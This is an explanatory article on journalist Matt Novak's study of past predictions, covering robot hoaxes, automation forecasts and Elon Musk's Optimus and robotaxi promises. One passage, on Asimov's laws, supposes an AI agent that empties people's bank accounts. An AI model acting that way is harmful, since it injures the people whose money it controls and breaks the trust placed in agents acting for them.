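# Matt Novak and Paleofuture on AI Hype and Promises About the Future

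## Who is Matt Novak, and how does he study past visions of the future?

Matt Novak is an American journalist who writes about what people in earlier decades expected the world to look like by now, and why. He started a blog on the subject, Paleofuture, in 2007, and he also uses the name for any such old vision, such as the flying car of the 1950s or the meal in a pill. He now reports on technology for Gizmodo, an American news site, where he often compares new claims about robots and AI with older ones that never came true. He does this most often with Elon Musk's claims.

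### From a class assignment to Gizmodo

Novak comes from the Minneapolis area and was studying journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee (UWM) when a writing class required every student to start a blog. He told Laura June in *5 Minutes on The Verge*, a July 2012 interview, that he was choosing between old comedy records and past visions of the future. His interest in past futures went back to family trips to Disney's Epcot park in the early 1990s, when he noticed that the park, which opened in 1982, showed a 1980s vision of the future.

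The blog drew 30,000 hits in its first two weeks, according to *Future shock* (2012), a profile from his old university, UWM. Novak attributed this to nobody else covering the topic. He left university one course short of his degree for a marketing job in Minneapolis, and for almost five years he kept the blog going unpaid on top of 60-to-70-hour work weeks. In late 2011, Smithsonian magazine offered to host it, and he quit his day job. He also wrote for The Daily, BBC Future and Pacific Standard, and gave up the last two in May 2013, when he moved the blog to Gizmodo. He told his Smithsonian readers in *The Paleofuture Blog Has Moved to Gizmodo* that he would remain its only author.

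Gizmodo laid him off in January 2023. He went back to running Paleofuture.com on his own, with an archive of everything since 2007 and a paid tier, Paleofuture+, whose members got extra articles, rare films and a chat server. The blog catalogue ooh.directory recorded nine posts in June 2023, nine in July, and four or five a month from October into the following spring. He was writing for Gizmodo again by about February 2024, and possibly a little earlier. The earliest sign of his return is an article about a faked photograph, discussed below. An undated Gizmodo staff list describes him as a staff reporter. He kept the independent site going until at least October 2024, and he was still writing for Gizmodo in August 2026.

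### How the method works

Novak works mostly from paper sources. So little of this material was online when he started that he had to build what he calls his "dead-tree" collection. The inventory in his first Gizmodo post includes comic strips, magazines, animation cels and press photos, along with toy rayguns and Space Age lunchboxes. Usborne (2012) reported in *Back to the future*, a profile for The Independent, that some of the collection came from eBay and some from business trips in Novak's marketing days. Brian Horrigan, a curator at the Minnesota Historical Society, gave him a file of his own correspondence with Buckminster Fuller, the designer who championed the geodesic dome. Asked for a favourite source, Novak picked "Closer Than We Think!", a newspaper comic strip that the commercial artist Arthur Radebaugh drew from 1958 to 1962. One instalment shows mail carriers using jetpacks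 to hop from house to house.

From there the work goes roughly like this:

1. He finds a prediction with a date on it. It may be in a newspaper, a magazine, a children's book or a film, or at a World's Fair.
2. He works out who made it and why. Was someone selling something, or afraid of something?
3. He compares it with what happened.
4. He reads it as evidence about the time that produced it.

Checking whether an old prediction was "right" is the part of the work that interests Novak least. He wrote in Gizmodo's *The Paleofuture Blog Is 7 Years Old Today* that it is fun but only a starting point. He wants to know why people made the prediction and what excited or terrified them at the time. His rule of thumb is that you can learn more from a prediction about the person who made it than about the future.

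The meal in a pill is a simple example of Novak's method. The prediction failed, since people still cook and eat. Novak asks who found the idea attractive, and he ties it to late nineteenth-century feminism. A pill would have freed women from spending the whole day in the kitchen, so the idea was in effect a complaint about housework.

Novak also thinks forecasts go wrong because one person or a small group draws a vision of the future, while a whole society builds the real one, and even the builders don't know what they will end up with. He told June that a designer's drawing of the car of 2020 may look ridiculous because of some fashion in plastic shorts that nobody foresaw. For the same reason, he denies that any prediction has ever been fully correct, since something is always a little off. He also sees no sign that forecasting has improved. In his opinion, people in 1900 were about as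 good at predicting 1930 as people in 1970 were at predicting 2000, and neither group was very good at it. He offered no count to support this.

It would be hard for Novak to estimate how often forecasts fail from his own collection, because striking old predictions are not a representative sample. Radebaugh's flying mail carriers are included because they are a pleasure to look at, while a dull forecast that came true, such as more telephones or motorways, is much less likely to get in. The archive is still good evidence of what Americans hoped for in 1958.

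Novak came to AI with two general beliefs about technology and the future that he had expressed years before ChatGPT. He told UWM in 2012 that he doesn't believe in the exponential growth of technology, because the changes that transformed life, like the telegraph or flight, come less often than people think. He told June that people least expect a future that is "more of the same", which seemed to him as likely as either a techno-utopia or the collapse of civilization.

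### A worked example: The Jetsons

Novak's longest work of this kind is his 2012 and 2013 series for Smithsonian on *The Jetsons*, an animated sitcom about a middle-class family in 2062. The show premiered on the American network ABC on September 23, 1962, and lasted one season. Novak wrote about its 24 episodes one at a time. In his opening essay, *50 Years of the Jetsons* (2012), he called the show "the single most important piece of 20th century futurism".

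Novak concedes that virtually nothing in *The Jetsons* was new in 1962. The artists borrowed from futurist books of the day, such as Arnold Barach's *1975: And the Changes to Come*, which forecast ultrasonic dishwashers and instant translation machines. They also borrowed from Googie, the swooping Space Age architecture of the coffee shops and petrol stations around Los Angeles. But the show packed these ideas into 25-minute episodes for children, who watched the same 24 over and over, as the first season ran on Saturday mornings for two decades before new episodes came in 1985. Novak also points to how people talk now. He had set up Google Alerts for words like "utopia", "Blade Runner" and "Jetsons", and "Jetsons" turned up more often and in more uses than any other reference to the future. In one week, the film director James Cameron applied it to interactive cinema and a writer on cars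 applied it to a design show.

In *The Jetsons*, the robot maid, Rosey, arrives in the first episode and gets a boyfriend in the eighth. The humanoid household assistant "easily makes the short list" of dreams still unfulfilled, according to the index of Smithsonian magazine's series *The Jetsons at 50*. The third episode centers on the flying car. The show did a lot to fix the flying car in the American imagination, though it didn't invent it. Novak told June that people who had gone from the horse and buggy to the moon in less than a century felt that flying cars were almost a given. He likes to ask whether public transport would look different today if George Jetson had taken a flying bus or a monorail to work.

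George Jetson's working day is the detail Novak takes most seriously. George works three hours a day, three days a week, and complains that it is killing him. On the radio programme BackStory's *His Boy Elroy*, Novak explained that this parodied a forecast people took for granted in the 1950s, that automation would shorten the working week without making anyone poorer. He mentioned government studies but didn't name any on air. Some sociologists worried that people with so much free time would lose their sense of purpose, and an episode in which Jane Jetson becomes depressed plays on that fear. The next section, on the history of automation, covers how those forecasts arose and what became of them.

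The series becomes critical in the fourth step of the method. Only the machines change in the Jetsons' world. There are no black characters, and Jane does not work outside the home. Novak reads the show as the white middle-class family of the 1950s moved a hundred years forward with better appliances, and he told Usborne that much of the futurism he studies has the same blind spot. On this reading, people who feel nostalgic for the show's future are also nostalgic for the family life of that decade.

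Novak argues that children also took the cartoon as a promise, and that as adults they feel cheated and ask where their jetpack is. When a reporter for CBS News' *The "retro-future" of "The Jetsons"* asked him about the missing flying car and robot maid, he called the complaint the mantra of retro-futurism. He also uses polls to test a nostalgic belief held by many Americans, that the country once stood united behind the space programme. Public approval of funding for Apollo peaked at 53 percent, around the first moon landing, and hovered between 35 and 45 percent for most of the 1960s. He explains the belief by noting that the baby boomers, who now do much of the remembering, were children playing astronaut at the time. The polls show that the belief is wrong, but he offers less evidence for his explanation of it, which is plausible.

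The same goes for his boldest claim, that the political and business leaders of 2012 had absorbed *The Jetsons* "during their most impressionable years". The rerun schedule makes it likely that many of them watched it, but Novak points to no leader or policy that it shaped. He partly admits this, writing that questions about what a different *Jetsons* might have done are impossible to answer, and he told Usborne that he was probably a fool to ask. He falls back on the claim that if children's television has any effect at all, this show had the most. The show's influence on how people *talk* about the future is much better supported, since anyone can see it in a news search.

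### Fake photographs and fake predictions

Novak's approach depends on dating predictions correctly. If somebody made a "1950s" prediction last month, it can't show what people hoped for in the 1950s. So a good part of his work is checking whether artefacts are what people think they are, and generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, has given him more to check.

One example is *That Viral Photo of a Man Smoking in McDonald's Was Made With AI*, the piece from about February 2024 that marks Novak's return to Gizmodo. The image, which showed a man in 1980s-style clothes smoking a cigarette in a McDonald's, had passed 21 million views on social media. Novak told readers it was completely fake. A picture like that is fairly harmless, but viewers treat it as they would a real photo, as a small piece of evidence about how people used to live.

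In August 2026, Novak wrote about a fake example of the past predictions he studies. *A16Z Brags That Its AI Is Great for Poisoning the Internet* describes an AI-generated video in which schoolchildren of the 1990s appear to predict how people will use computers. One says that computers will probably do our homework, and another says that they might make movies for us. Justine Moore, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), had posted the video on July 28 as proof of how well Flux 3, a model made by Black Forest Labs, generates "historical footage". Her firm had announced an investment in Black Forest Labs in 2024.

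Moore's post revealed which model made the clip, so Novak didn't need forensic tools. Instead, he could compare the clip with real predictions he had covered on Paleofuture.com. In 1988 a first grader in Kentucky wrote of wanting a robot to do homework, and children had been predicting much the same since the 1950s. The fake children say what real ones said, which is a large part of why the clip is convincing. But Novak took the line about movies as a nod to present-day technology boosters who expect AI to replace Hollywood films. He usually asks who made a prediction and why, and here the answer is that the clip expresses hopes from 2026.

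Novak calls the clip fairly innocuous but worries about what comes after it, such as a newly "discovered" angle on the Kennedy assassination or on the plane that hit the Pentagon in 2001. He also worries about people rejecting what is real. Some professional baseball players had begun to insist that Babe Ruth never existed, supposedly because there was no film of him, although a fair amount survives. Once people know that convincing fakes are possible, public figures can also dismiss real footage as fake. This advantage is called the liar's dividend, and Novak says President Trump benefits from it. The only remedy Novak offers is "proper skepticism", which his own examples show people can easily overdo.

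### Opinion in the open

Novak does not pretend to be neutral. In his farewell essay for Gizmodo in January 2023, he credited the site's success to its freedom to "call bullshit in plain language". He wrote that the big newspapers do great reporting, but that their news desks could not call Donald Trump a white supremacist or Elon Musk an oligarch who makes billions from government coffers, "even though those things were objectively true". He said nobody had ever called him unbiased, but he hoped people could call him accurate.

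Novak asks readers to hold him to the facts and to expect opinions. It is fair to do so, but readers have to separate the two because he tends to mix them. Readers can look up how much public money Musk's companies receive, while "oligarch" is a judgement on that money, yet Novak treats both as objective truth. His article on the fake children also mixes fact and opinion. The date of Moore's post, the a16z investment and the Kentucky first grader are all checkable. But Moore said only that the model was "exceptional" at historical footage, and he said openly that a model had made the clip. The boast about "poisoning the internet" is the headline's interpretation, and the suggestion that the video might be "subtle propaganda" for AI is Novak's guess at a motive.

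## What do his histories of robots and automation show?

Two old forecasts recur in Novak's work on robots. In the 1930s, many Americans expected machines to take their jobs, and newspapers also ran stories about machines turning violent. By the 1950s and 1960s, a more hopeful forecast had become common, that automation would create a leisure society with little work and plenty of free time. Alpha, a British robot Novak has written about several times, belongs to the earlier, frightening forecast.

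### The robot that shot its inventor

In the autumn of 1932, American newspapers reported that a robot had shot its inventor, Harry May, in Brighton, England. According to the story, May was showing guests Alpha, his two-ton mechanical man, which could fire a pistol at a target. He put the gun in the robot's hand and crossed the room to set up the target. Alpha stood up without an order, ignored May's shouts to drop the gun, and shot him in the hand, shattering the bones. Then it obeyed him and went back to its chair. "I always had a feeling that Alpha would turn on me some day," May supposedly said while a doctor treated him.

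Novak retold this version in Gizmodo's *Alpha the Robot Shoots His Inventor (1932)*, alongside a much duller one he had found in only one newspaper, Utah's Ogden Standard-Examiner. In that account, May was loading a cartridge when the gun went off early and burned his hand. Even so, the headline was "Maker Is Shot by Robot He Invented".

A third account dates from November 1934, when May brought Alpha to Macy's department store in New York. In Gizmodo's *Coming to America*, Novak quotes Time magazine's report, which said that the pistol had once fired without warning and taken the skin off May's arm from wrist to elbow. The sources therefore disagree about how badly May was hurt, and Novak chose the milder version when he wrote in Slate's *A Robot Has Shot Its Master* (2011) that it was only "a minor burn". Neither account describes Alpha getting up and disobeying orders. Time's writer also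 noticed that bolts held the robot's feet to the floor, which makes the walk across the room even harder to believe.

Novak argues that so many papers printed the story because people wanted something to blame during the Great Depression. Unemployment in the United States reached nearly 25 percent by 1933. In a later post on Alpha, which Gizmodo Australia carried, he cites the writer Virginia Postrel's figure that about a quarter of jobless Americans blamed automation by the end of the Depression.

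Novak's best-known evidence is an editorial from the Ruston Daily Leader in Louisiana, which he reprinted in Gizmodo's *Our Dread of Robots (1932)*, but it is weaker than it looks. Its writer compared Alpha to Frankenstein's monster and announced that "a robot has shot its master", but never mentioned unemployment. He called the runaway mechanical man the modern ghost story and attributed the dread to the way machinery had changed everybody's daily life. In Slate, Novak also quotes a Bruce Catton editorial, published a day later in an Ohio paper, as if it were a separate source. The passage is almost identical to the one in the Louisiana paper, so both probably came from one syndicated column. The story's spread is good evidence that editors liked it, but much weaker evidence that readers believed it.

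### Who was working the robots?

May said that Alpha recognised speech and picked its replies from recordings on 20 or 30 wax cylinders. Novak thinks this "quite unlikely". *Alpha* (2013), a page on David Buckley's website about the history of robots, says that an assistant hidden offstage "almost certainly" worked the machine and that May's technical explanation was showmanship.

Other robots of the time did respond to sound in a limited way. Elektro, which the electrical company Westinghouse showed at the 1939 New York World's Fair, appeared to follow spoken commands. According to Today I Found Out's *The World's First Celebrity Robot*, it responded only to the rhythm of the phrases, so its handler was sending coded pulses while seeming to chat. Paul Von Kunits, a New York radio engineer, built an "Iron Man" out of a knight's costume, with pulleys to move the arms. According to Pacific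 Standard's *Time Machine*, Radio-Craft magazine published the schematics in July 1931. They included push-buttons for the operator and a microphone circuit that let the robot "react" to tones of voice. A furniture store hired the Iron Man for a month to "answer" shoppers' questions.

Reporters sometimes started the exaggeration. They claimed that Televox, an earlier Westinghouse robot, could manage an entire home by remote control, and its maker worked hard to correct them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Elektro the Motoman Had the Biggest Brain at the 1939 World's Fair*.

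Some of the robots in Novak's histories were people in costume. In a 2009 Gizmodo post, *Man or Machine? (1933)*, he complained of having to wade through "exaggeration, distortion, and lies" in old robot stories, and was relieved to find a California "robot" that was plainly a man in glass goggles. Gizmodo's *5 Robots That Were Actually Just Humans in Costume* includes Rupert, who smoked and poured drinks at the Savoy hotel in London in 1938. Rupert was a man in make-up with a stiff walk, though one newspaper reported that he had cost $20,000 to build. The full list, published by Gizmodo Australia, also includes Miss Honeywell, whom a newsreel company presented in 1968 as the world's first robotic woman.

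The best-documented case comes from an interview Novak did himself. In 1959 the United States held an exhibition in Moscow to show Soviet visitors the benefits of American capitalism. It included the RCA-Whirlpool "Miracle Kitchen", which had a floor cleaner that seemed to come out of the wall by itself. The host of a promotional film said the cleaner steered by sensing an electrical path in the floor. In 2015, Novak telephoned Joe Maxwell, a designer then in his 80s who had worked on the kitchen. Maxwell told him that a person behind a two-way mirror controlled the cleaner and the dishwasher by radio. He first said they did this "for expediency more than it was for lack of technology", then corrected himself and said there was a lack of technology too. Novak told the story in *Elon Musk's Robot Tricks Were Used on Soviets in the 1950s, Too*, which Gizmodo published in October 2024 after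 Tesla showed off its Optimus robots.

One designer's memory after more than 50 years is imperfect evidence, but Maxwell was there and had little reason to invent an unflattering story about his own work. Knowing this history is also useful because it gives anyone watching a robot perform a reason to ask who is controlling it, even if most demonstrations are honest.

### Lost jobs and free time

A real fight over jobs lay behind the gun-toting robots of the 1930s. Novak recounts in Slate that the American Federation of Musicians spent more than $500,000 in 1930 on a campaign against "robot music", meaning recordings. Its newspaper advertisements showed menacing mechanical men. The union's president, Joseph Weber, predicted in 1931 that the only living thing around a cinema would soon be the person selling tickets. Weber exaggerated, but recorded sound did put live musicians out of work in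 cinemas, as they had feared.

Three decades later, the mood on American television was quite different. In Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Most Ridiculous Lie*, Novak quotes Walter Cronkite, a widely trusted newsman, telling CBS viewers in 1967 that technology was "opening a new world of leisure time". Cronkite cited a government report that projected a 30-hour work week for Americans by 2000, with month-long vacations as the rule.

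The forecast was right that the workweek would shrink, but it overestimated by how much. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, rank-and-file workers in private business averaged about 38 hours a week in 1967 and about 34 in 2000, roughly half the eight-hour drop needed to match the forecast. Part-time jobs had also become more common, so the average fell by more than the hours of an ordinary full-time job. Month-long vacations did not become standard, and U.S. federal law still doesn't require employers to give any paid vacation.

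Who benefits from a labour-saving machine depends on how the firm uses it. Suppose new equipment lets nine people do the work of ten. The firm can give all ten a shorter week at the same pay, make more goods with the same staff, or dismiss one of them. The leisure forecasts assumed the shorter week. Novak raises the same issue when he responds to Musk's promise of a universal high income by asking "who owns the robots?"

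Some people thought the leisure itself would be a disaster. On January 4, 1959, Parade magazine ran an article called "Will Robots Make People Obsolete?", which Novak quotes in the same piece. In Parade's future, "mankind's major struggle will be against boredom", and the suicide rate climbs as people lose that struggle. Government and family life wither away. A board of supervisors umpires games and runs competitive exams to decide who gets the few remaining jobs. Parade gave no date for this future, which was to arrive "when and if" robots did people's work for them. That hasn't happened yet, so nobody can call the forecast wrong.

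### Do hard times make robots frightening?

Novak argues in Gizmodo that the mood changes with the economy. He says people pictured robots as scary in the 1930s because automation was a threat in a bad economy, and that when times are better "technologists love to push robots as our saviors". Alpha and Cronkite fit this theory well, as does 2011, when Novak noticed in Slate that fear of robots in the workplace had returned along with worries about jobs.

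The Parade article, which he quotes a few paragraphs earlier, fits badly. In January 1959 the United States had just come out of a short recession, but it was much more prosperous than in 1932, and Parade was still describing a robot future full of suicides. People also feared robots before the Depression. Paleo-Future's *The Robot is a Terrible Creature (1922)* (2007) reproduces a newspaper story about *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot". The story's writer joked that if someone like Henry Ford ever manufactured robots, "we're all goners".

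Robots also stood for streamlined modern living in the early 1930s, so they had what Pacific Standard calls "a mixed reputation." Steve Carper, who writes about the history of robots, argues in *We Buy Us a Robot* (Flying Cars and Food Pills, 2018) that newspapers ran cheerful robot stories partly because of the Depression, since editors wanted something that looked forward to a recovery. His argument is nearly the opposite of Novak's theory. Novak himself describes the Technocracy movement, which began in New York in 1932 and wanted engineers to replace politicians. One issue of its magazine had a robot on the cover and offered a choice between 30 million unemployed and a guaranteed income of $20,000 for every family.

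His most recent evidence is also mixed. *Kids of 2026 Make Futuristic Predictions* (Novak, 2026) pairs children's forecasts from 1976 and 1977 with ones that the New York Times collected from 10-year-olds. Two of the 1970s children came from Steubenville, Ohio. Mary Bohen looked forward to a robot teacher and a robot maid, while Pietro Sincropi expected more young people to be out of work. Fifty years later, Amani Green of Denver predicted both robot butlers for "higher-class citizens" and a job shortage caused by AI. If one child can hold both views at once, the state of the economy can't fully explain why people hold either. But Novak picked these examples to show a resemblance, so they can't establish how common either view was.

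Novak observed in his Slate article that the people who saw a glorious future past the Depression were mostly well off. Walter Gifford, who promised an "industrial Utopia" in 1931, was president of the telephone company AT&T, while Weber spoke for musicians who were losing their jobs. Who was speaking and what they stood to gain or lose explains these cases better than the year does. This explanation also fits Novak's usual method of asking who made a prediction and why. The Parade example may also require distinguishing the fear of losing wages from the fear of losing a purpose, which is easier to dwell on when wages are secure.

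Someone could test all this by taking every robot story in a newspaper archive from 1920 to 1970, grading each as hopeful or fearful without looking at the date, and comparing the results with unemployment. Novak offers no such test, and his theory is the sort of simple story he warns against. When he spoke to Education Futures about the legend of Nikola Tesla, he repeatedly stressed the need for skepticism about oversimplified history.

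### What does a failed prediction prove?

A collection of wrong predictions doesn't show that the latest prediction is wrong too. In a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research on AI risk, Muehlhauser (2016) examined the argument that because people have over-hyped AI before, perhaps everyone should discount what they hear now. A collection like Novak's can't show how large that discount should be.

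A correct forecast is easy to miss because the thing it describes has become ordinary. Besides a robot maid, Mary Bohen expected "a pocket computer that has everything you can name", which is a fair description of a smartphone. Novak put her forecast under the heading of robot servants and passed over the pocket computer, though he does record other successes, such as bionic limbs.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. Suppose people made 1,000 forecasts in 1960, of which 400 failed and 600 came true. A collector keeps 30 percent of the failures, because they are funny, and 2 percent of the successes, because they are dull. The collection then holds 120 failures and 12 successes, so a visitor would think that 91 percent of forecasts fail, when the true figure is 40 percent. If 800 had failed and 200 had come true, and the collector had kept 15 percent of the failures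 and 6 percent of the successes, the collection would hold the same numbers of each. Nobody could tell from those 132 items whether the real failure rate was 40 or 80 percent. To find out, somebody would have to start from a complete batch, such as every forecast in a year's issues of one magazine, and check how each turned out.

A forecast can be right about whether a machine can be built but wrong about when it will arrive or what it will do to society. In a late-1960s television special, Cronkite showed a home console that let a man do his normal business without going to an office and printed out news on demand. The presenter of WNYC Studios' *Future History of Newspaper Industry* credited him with getting the future of newspaper delivery "half right". People now do work at home on machines like that, but most of them don't have a 30-hour week. The Moscow floor cleaner was a fake in 1959,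 but self-driving vacuum cleaners are now common household goods, so the fakery showed only that its makers couldn't build one yet.

Novak's case is strongest on the promised social effects of robots. He concedes in Gizmodo that robots are "certainly on the way" but says the promises about what they will mean for society "have never panned out". "Never" is too strong, since working hours did fall, but technology did advance for decades without producing the promised leisure society.

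His histories are less help in judging what a new kind of machine can do. He came close to saying so himself in September 2026, when the investor Tyler Winklevoss proposed that AI companies build in Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics. These come from a 1942 short story, and the first forbids a robot to injure a human being. In *Noted Brain Genius Tyler Winklevoss Thinks Isaac Asimov Already Solved the AI*, Novak (2026) objected that the current worry is about AI agents, programs that act on their own and have no body. An agent that emptied people's bank accounts might not count as injuring anyone. Besides, Asimov's story is about a robot that gets stuck between two of the laws. The same objection limits what anyone can learn from Alpha. If a hidden assistant ran it, it couldn't rebel, but that is no reason to trust software that acts without an operator.

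It is harder to reason from past failures in the old arguments about whether machines can think, because both sides made mistakes. In the Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950), the Harvard computer pioneer Howard Aiken was "infuriated" by suggestions that any computer could think. A scientist in MIT's *CBS's Tomorrow—"The Thinking Machine"*, a television film of about 1960, said he would not agree that machines think until he saw one "producing genuinely new things". Another scientist in the film expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. The forum post *From 1962—"Computers and Human Behavior"* quotes a bolder prediction, made in 1958 by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem.

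They were badly wrong about the date. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997. In 1976 the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, about colouring maps, but they devised the argument themselves and used a computer to check its many cases. In 1996 EQP, a program by the computer scientist William McCune, found a proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. EQP's proof meets the skeptical scientist's demand for something new, whether or not the program's work counts as thinking.

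The missed deadlines still persuaded many people that AI was a distant prospect. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* set out the broken promises of the 1960s, including Simon's promise that machines would do any work a man can do by 1985, under a line describing thinking computers as now "far off". Readers would have been right to conclude from this record that AI would arrive later than its inventors promised, but wrong to conclude that a computer would never prove an important new theorem.

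## How does he judge Elon Musk's promises about robots, cars and AI?

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, often gives dates for his predictions, so Novak can check them. In April 2024 Novak listed the failed ones in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Worst Predictions and Broken Promises of the Past 15 Years*. He conceded that some predictions had come true, "mostly thanks to his brilliant team of people at SpaceX", and asked what motive Musk might have for hyping technologies long before they are ready.

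Like Novak's collection of old forecasts, a list of worst predictions can't give a failure rate. The New York Times's count is more useful because it includes the promises Musk kept. It covers those he made on Twitter (now X) and on Tesla's earnings calls since 2011. FlowingData (2026) reports that Musk makes more promises than he used to, but that the number he fulfils each year has changed little in five years. The share he misses therefore appears to be rising, though this may be partly because newer promises have had less time to come true. Even so, the count supports Novak's complaint better than his own list does.

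### Who was controlling Optimus?

Musk announced Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, in 2021 with a person dancing in a robot costume. In January 2024 he posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt, and viewers noticed a hand slipping into the frame. Someone just off camera was making the movements and the robot was copying them. Controlling a robot remotely like this is called teleoperation, and engineers have used it since the 1940s.

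By May, rival companies were adding reassurances to their videos, Novak reported in Gizmodo's *Robot Makers Try to Reassure Public They’re Legit*. The Chinese company Astribot put the words "no teleoperation" in the corner of a video in which its robot poured wine and ironed a shirt. The Canadian company Sanctuary AI labelled its robot "autonomous". Brett Adcock, co-founder of the American company Figure, wrote that one of its videos involved "no teleop" and ran at normal speed without cuts. Novak sarcastically credited Musk with a public service. The timing fits, but Novak quotes no company giving Musk's video as its reason. New Atlas' *Busted* also reports that Musk posted a clarification after observers called him out, which Novak leaves out.

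The "We, Robot" event on October 10, 2024, at the Warner Bros. studios near Los Angeles, was a more serious case. Optimus robots danced, chatted with guests and mixed drinks, while Musk talked about robots that would mow lawns and watch children and gave no sign that people were helping them. Novak's Gizmodo article, *Elon Musk’s Beer-Pouring Optimus Robots Are Not Autonomous*, drew on the tech evangelist Robert Scoble, who asked how much of one robot was AI. The robot or its operator replied that "it might be some", and a Tesla engineer told him that AI ran the walking. Novak reasoned that a truly independent robot would have bragged about it. The inference is weak, but he was right about the operators. Days later the Optimus engineer Milan Kovac wrote that the robots were "human assisted to some extent", according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event*.

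It is less clear how far Tesla deceived its guests. Gene Munster, an investor who was there, said the operators had "fooled" him, according to The Star's *Musk counters Tesla bot blowback with video asserting progress* (2024). But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune's *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* that at least one robot told guests a human was assisting it. Novak wrote that Musk had "tricked a lot of people", which fairly describes the presentation on stage, though some operators were open about what they were doing.

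A week later, Tesla posted a video of Optimus walking around a factory, climbing stairs and handing out drinks. In Gizmodo's *Tesla Makes ‘Autonomous’ Robot Look Cooler With Sped-Up Video*, Novak pointed out that parts of it ran at two, eight and ten times normal speed. The robot wore a tether that Tesla didn't explain, and the label "autonomous" disappeared while it climbed the stairs. Novak thought it safe to assume that a person was controlling it then, and Tesla didn't answer his questions. But Tesla gave the speeds in its own captions, so it was much more open here than in the video with the shirt.

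Novak also considers Optimus far behind its competitors, but on thin evidence. In *This New Robot Is So Far Ahead of Elon Musk's Optimus* (March 2024), he judged a Figure video to be "heads above anything Tesla has demonstrated". In July 2026 Musk told investors that rivals' demonstrations were "preprogrammed or remote controlled" and that no humanoid robot could yet do general tasks. In *Tesla Stock Falls After Elon Musk Frets Over the Difficulty* (2026), Novak called this an excuse and again pointed to videos from Figure and Boston Dynamics. He did mention that people have accused Figure of using teleoperation, which its CEO denies. But he is relying on companies' own videos, a kind of evidence he won't accept from Tesla. A fair comparison would have the robots do the same job in front of independent observers, and he cites no such test.

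### How many robots has Tesla built?

In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla would have produced about 10,000 Optimus robots by the end of the year. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk*, counts this among the robot predictions that have already failed. By July 2026 Musk sounded much more cautious, telling investors that Optimus would be the hardest product Tesla had ever tried to make in large numbers, because every part was new. Novak contrasted this with Musk's earlier talk of 10 billion robots by 2040. The headline on Novak's article links the remarks to a 14 percent fall in Tesla's share price, but Tesla had also just reported spending $1.1 billion more cash than it took in, so Optimus may not have been the main reason.

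Tesla's production of Optimus robots did increase. Gil (2026), in *Tesla Wants to Build 20,000 Optimus Robots a Week*, relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Tesla made several hundred a week in August, up from a few dozen some months earlier. If that means 400 a week, Tesla would make about 21,000 in a year. That would be twice what Musk promised for 2025 and about 2 percent of the rate Tesla is aiming for, 20,000 a week.

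The robots also don't do much useful work yet. Each hand and forearm has more than 100 screws and other small parts that workers must install manually, and the hands don't last under sustained use. The robots take several days to learn a basic task. Tesla keeps most of them for testing, training and data collection.

In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla had delayed customer deliveries of the robot to late 2027. Musk also warned investors not to expect large sales in 2027 and said the goal of 20,000 robots a week was at least a year away, according to 易 (2026) in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Tesla did not disclose how many robots it had made. In early December, Musk said large-scale production would likely come in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes'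 *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026).

### Driverless cars, from 1939 to the Cybercab

Novak knew the history of driverless cars long before he wrote about Musk's. His May 2013 article for Smithsonian magazine, *The National Automated Highway System That Almost Was*, covered part of that history. Americans had seen automated highways at the 1939 New York World's Fair and on Disney's television programme in 1958. In 1991 Congress authorised $650 million over six years to develop an automated highway system. A consortium that included General Motors and Carnegie Mellon University worked on "hands-off, feet-off" driving, and on July 22, 1997 its test cars drove themselves along 7.6 miles of Interstate 15 in San Diego. The Associated Press reported that a prototype highway should be running by 2002.

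The automated highway never opened, and Novak blames the law, which required a demonstration by 1997 but gave little direction on the research and never defined a "fully automated highway system". The engineers could therefore pass their test without bringing a usable road much closer. Even so, Novak was fairly hopeful in 2013. He wrote of a growing sense that the driverless car might be "closer than we think", and some people at the time wrongly expected it to be mainstream within five years.

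Musk made his best-known promise about cars in April 2019, and Novak included it in his 2024 Gizmodo list under the title *Robotaxis by 2020*. A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year," Musk said, adding that regulators would approve them at least somewhere. He also compared buying a car without self-driving hardware to buying a horse, and said that only Tesla had the hardware. Novak said Musk might still be the one to deliver robotaxis at scale, "but we'll believe it when we see it."

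Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in June 2025, with 10 to 12 Model Y cars and a human supervisor in each. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's cars had driven 380,000 miles without a supervisor on board by late July 2026 and more than a million by September 3. That day the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, started carrying passengers in Austin, Texas. Within hours, the federal road safety agency began investigating how Tesla had certified the car, because some safety rules require a brake pedal and rear-view mirrors, according to *Tesla Rolls Out Cybercab Rides—and the Feds Roll Out an Investigation* (Gil, 2026).

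In October 2024 Novak joked that the Cybercab was "still 2-3 years away, just as it has been for the past decade". The first rides came just under two years later, so this time the estimate was about right.

On December 2, 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but did not say whether this included supervised miles. In *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari compares this with the more than 200 million that Waymo, the American market leader, had reached by August. The Cybercab now runs in Austin and Dallas and is due in Miami on December 10.

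How Tesla compares with Waymo depends on the measure. In mid-November Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in Texas and Waymo had 1,321, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). But a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet. In October Musk declared victory after Tesla's cars drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week nationally.

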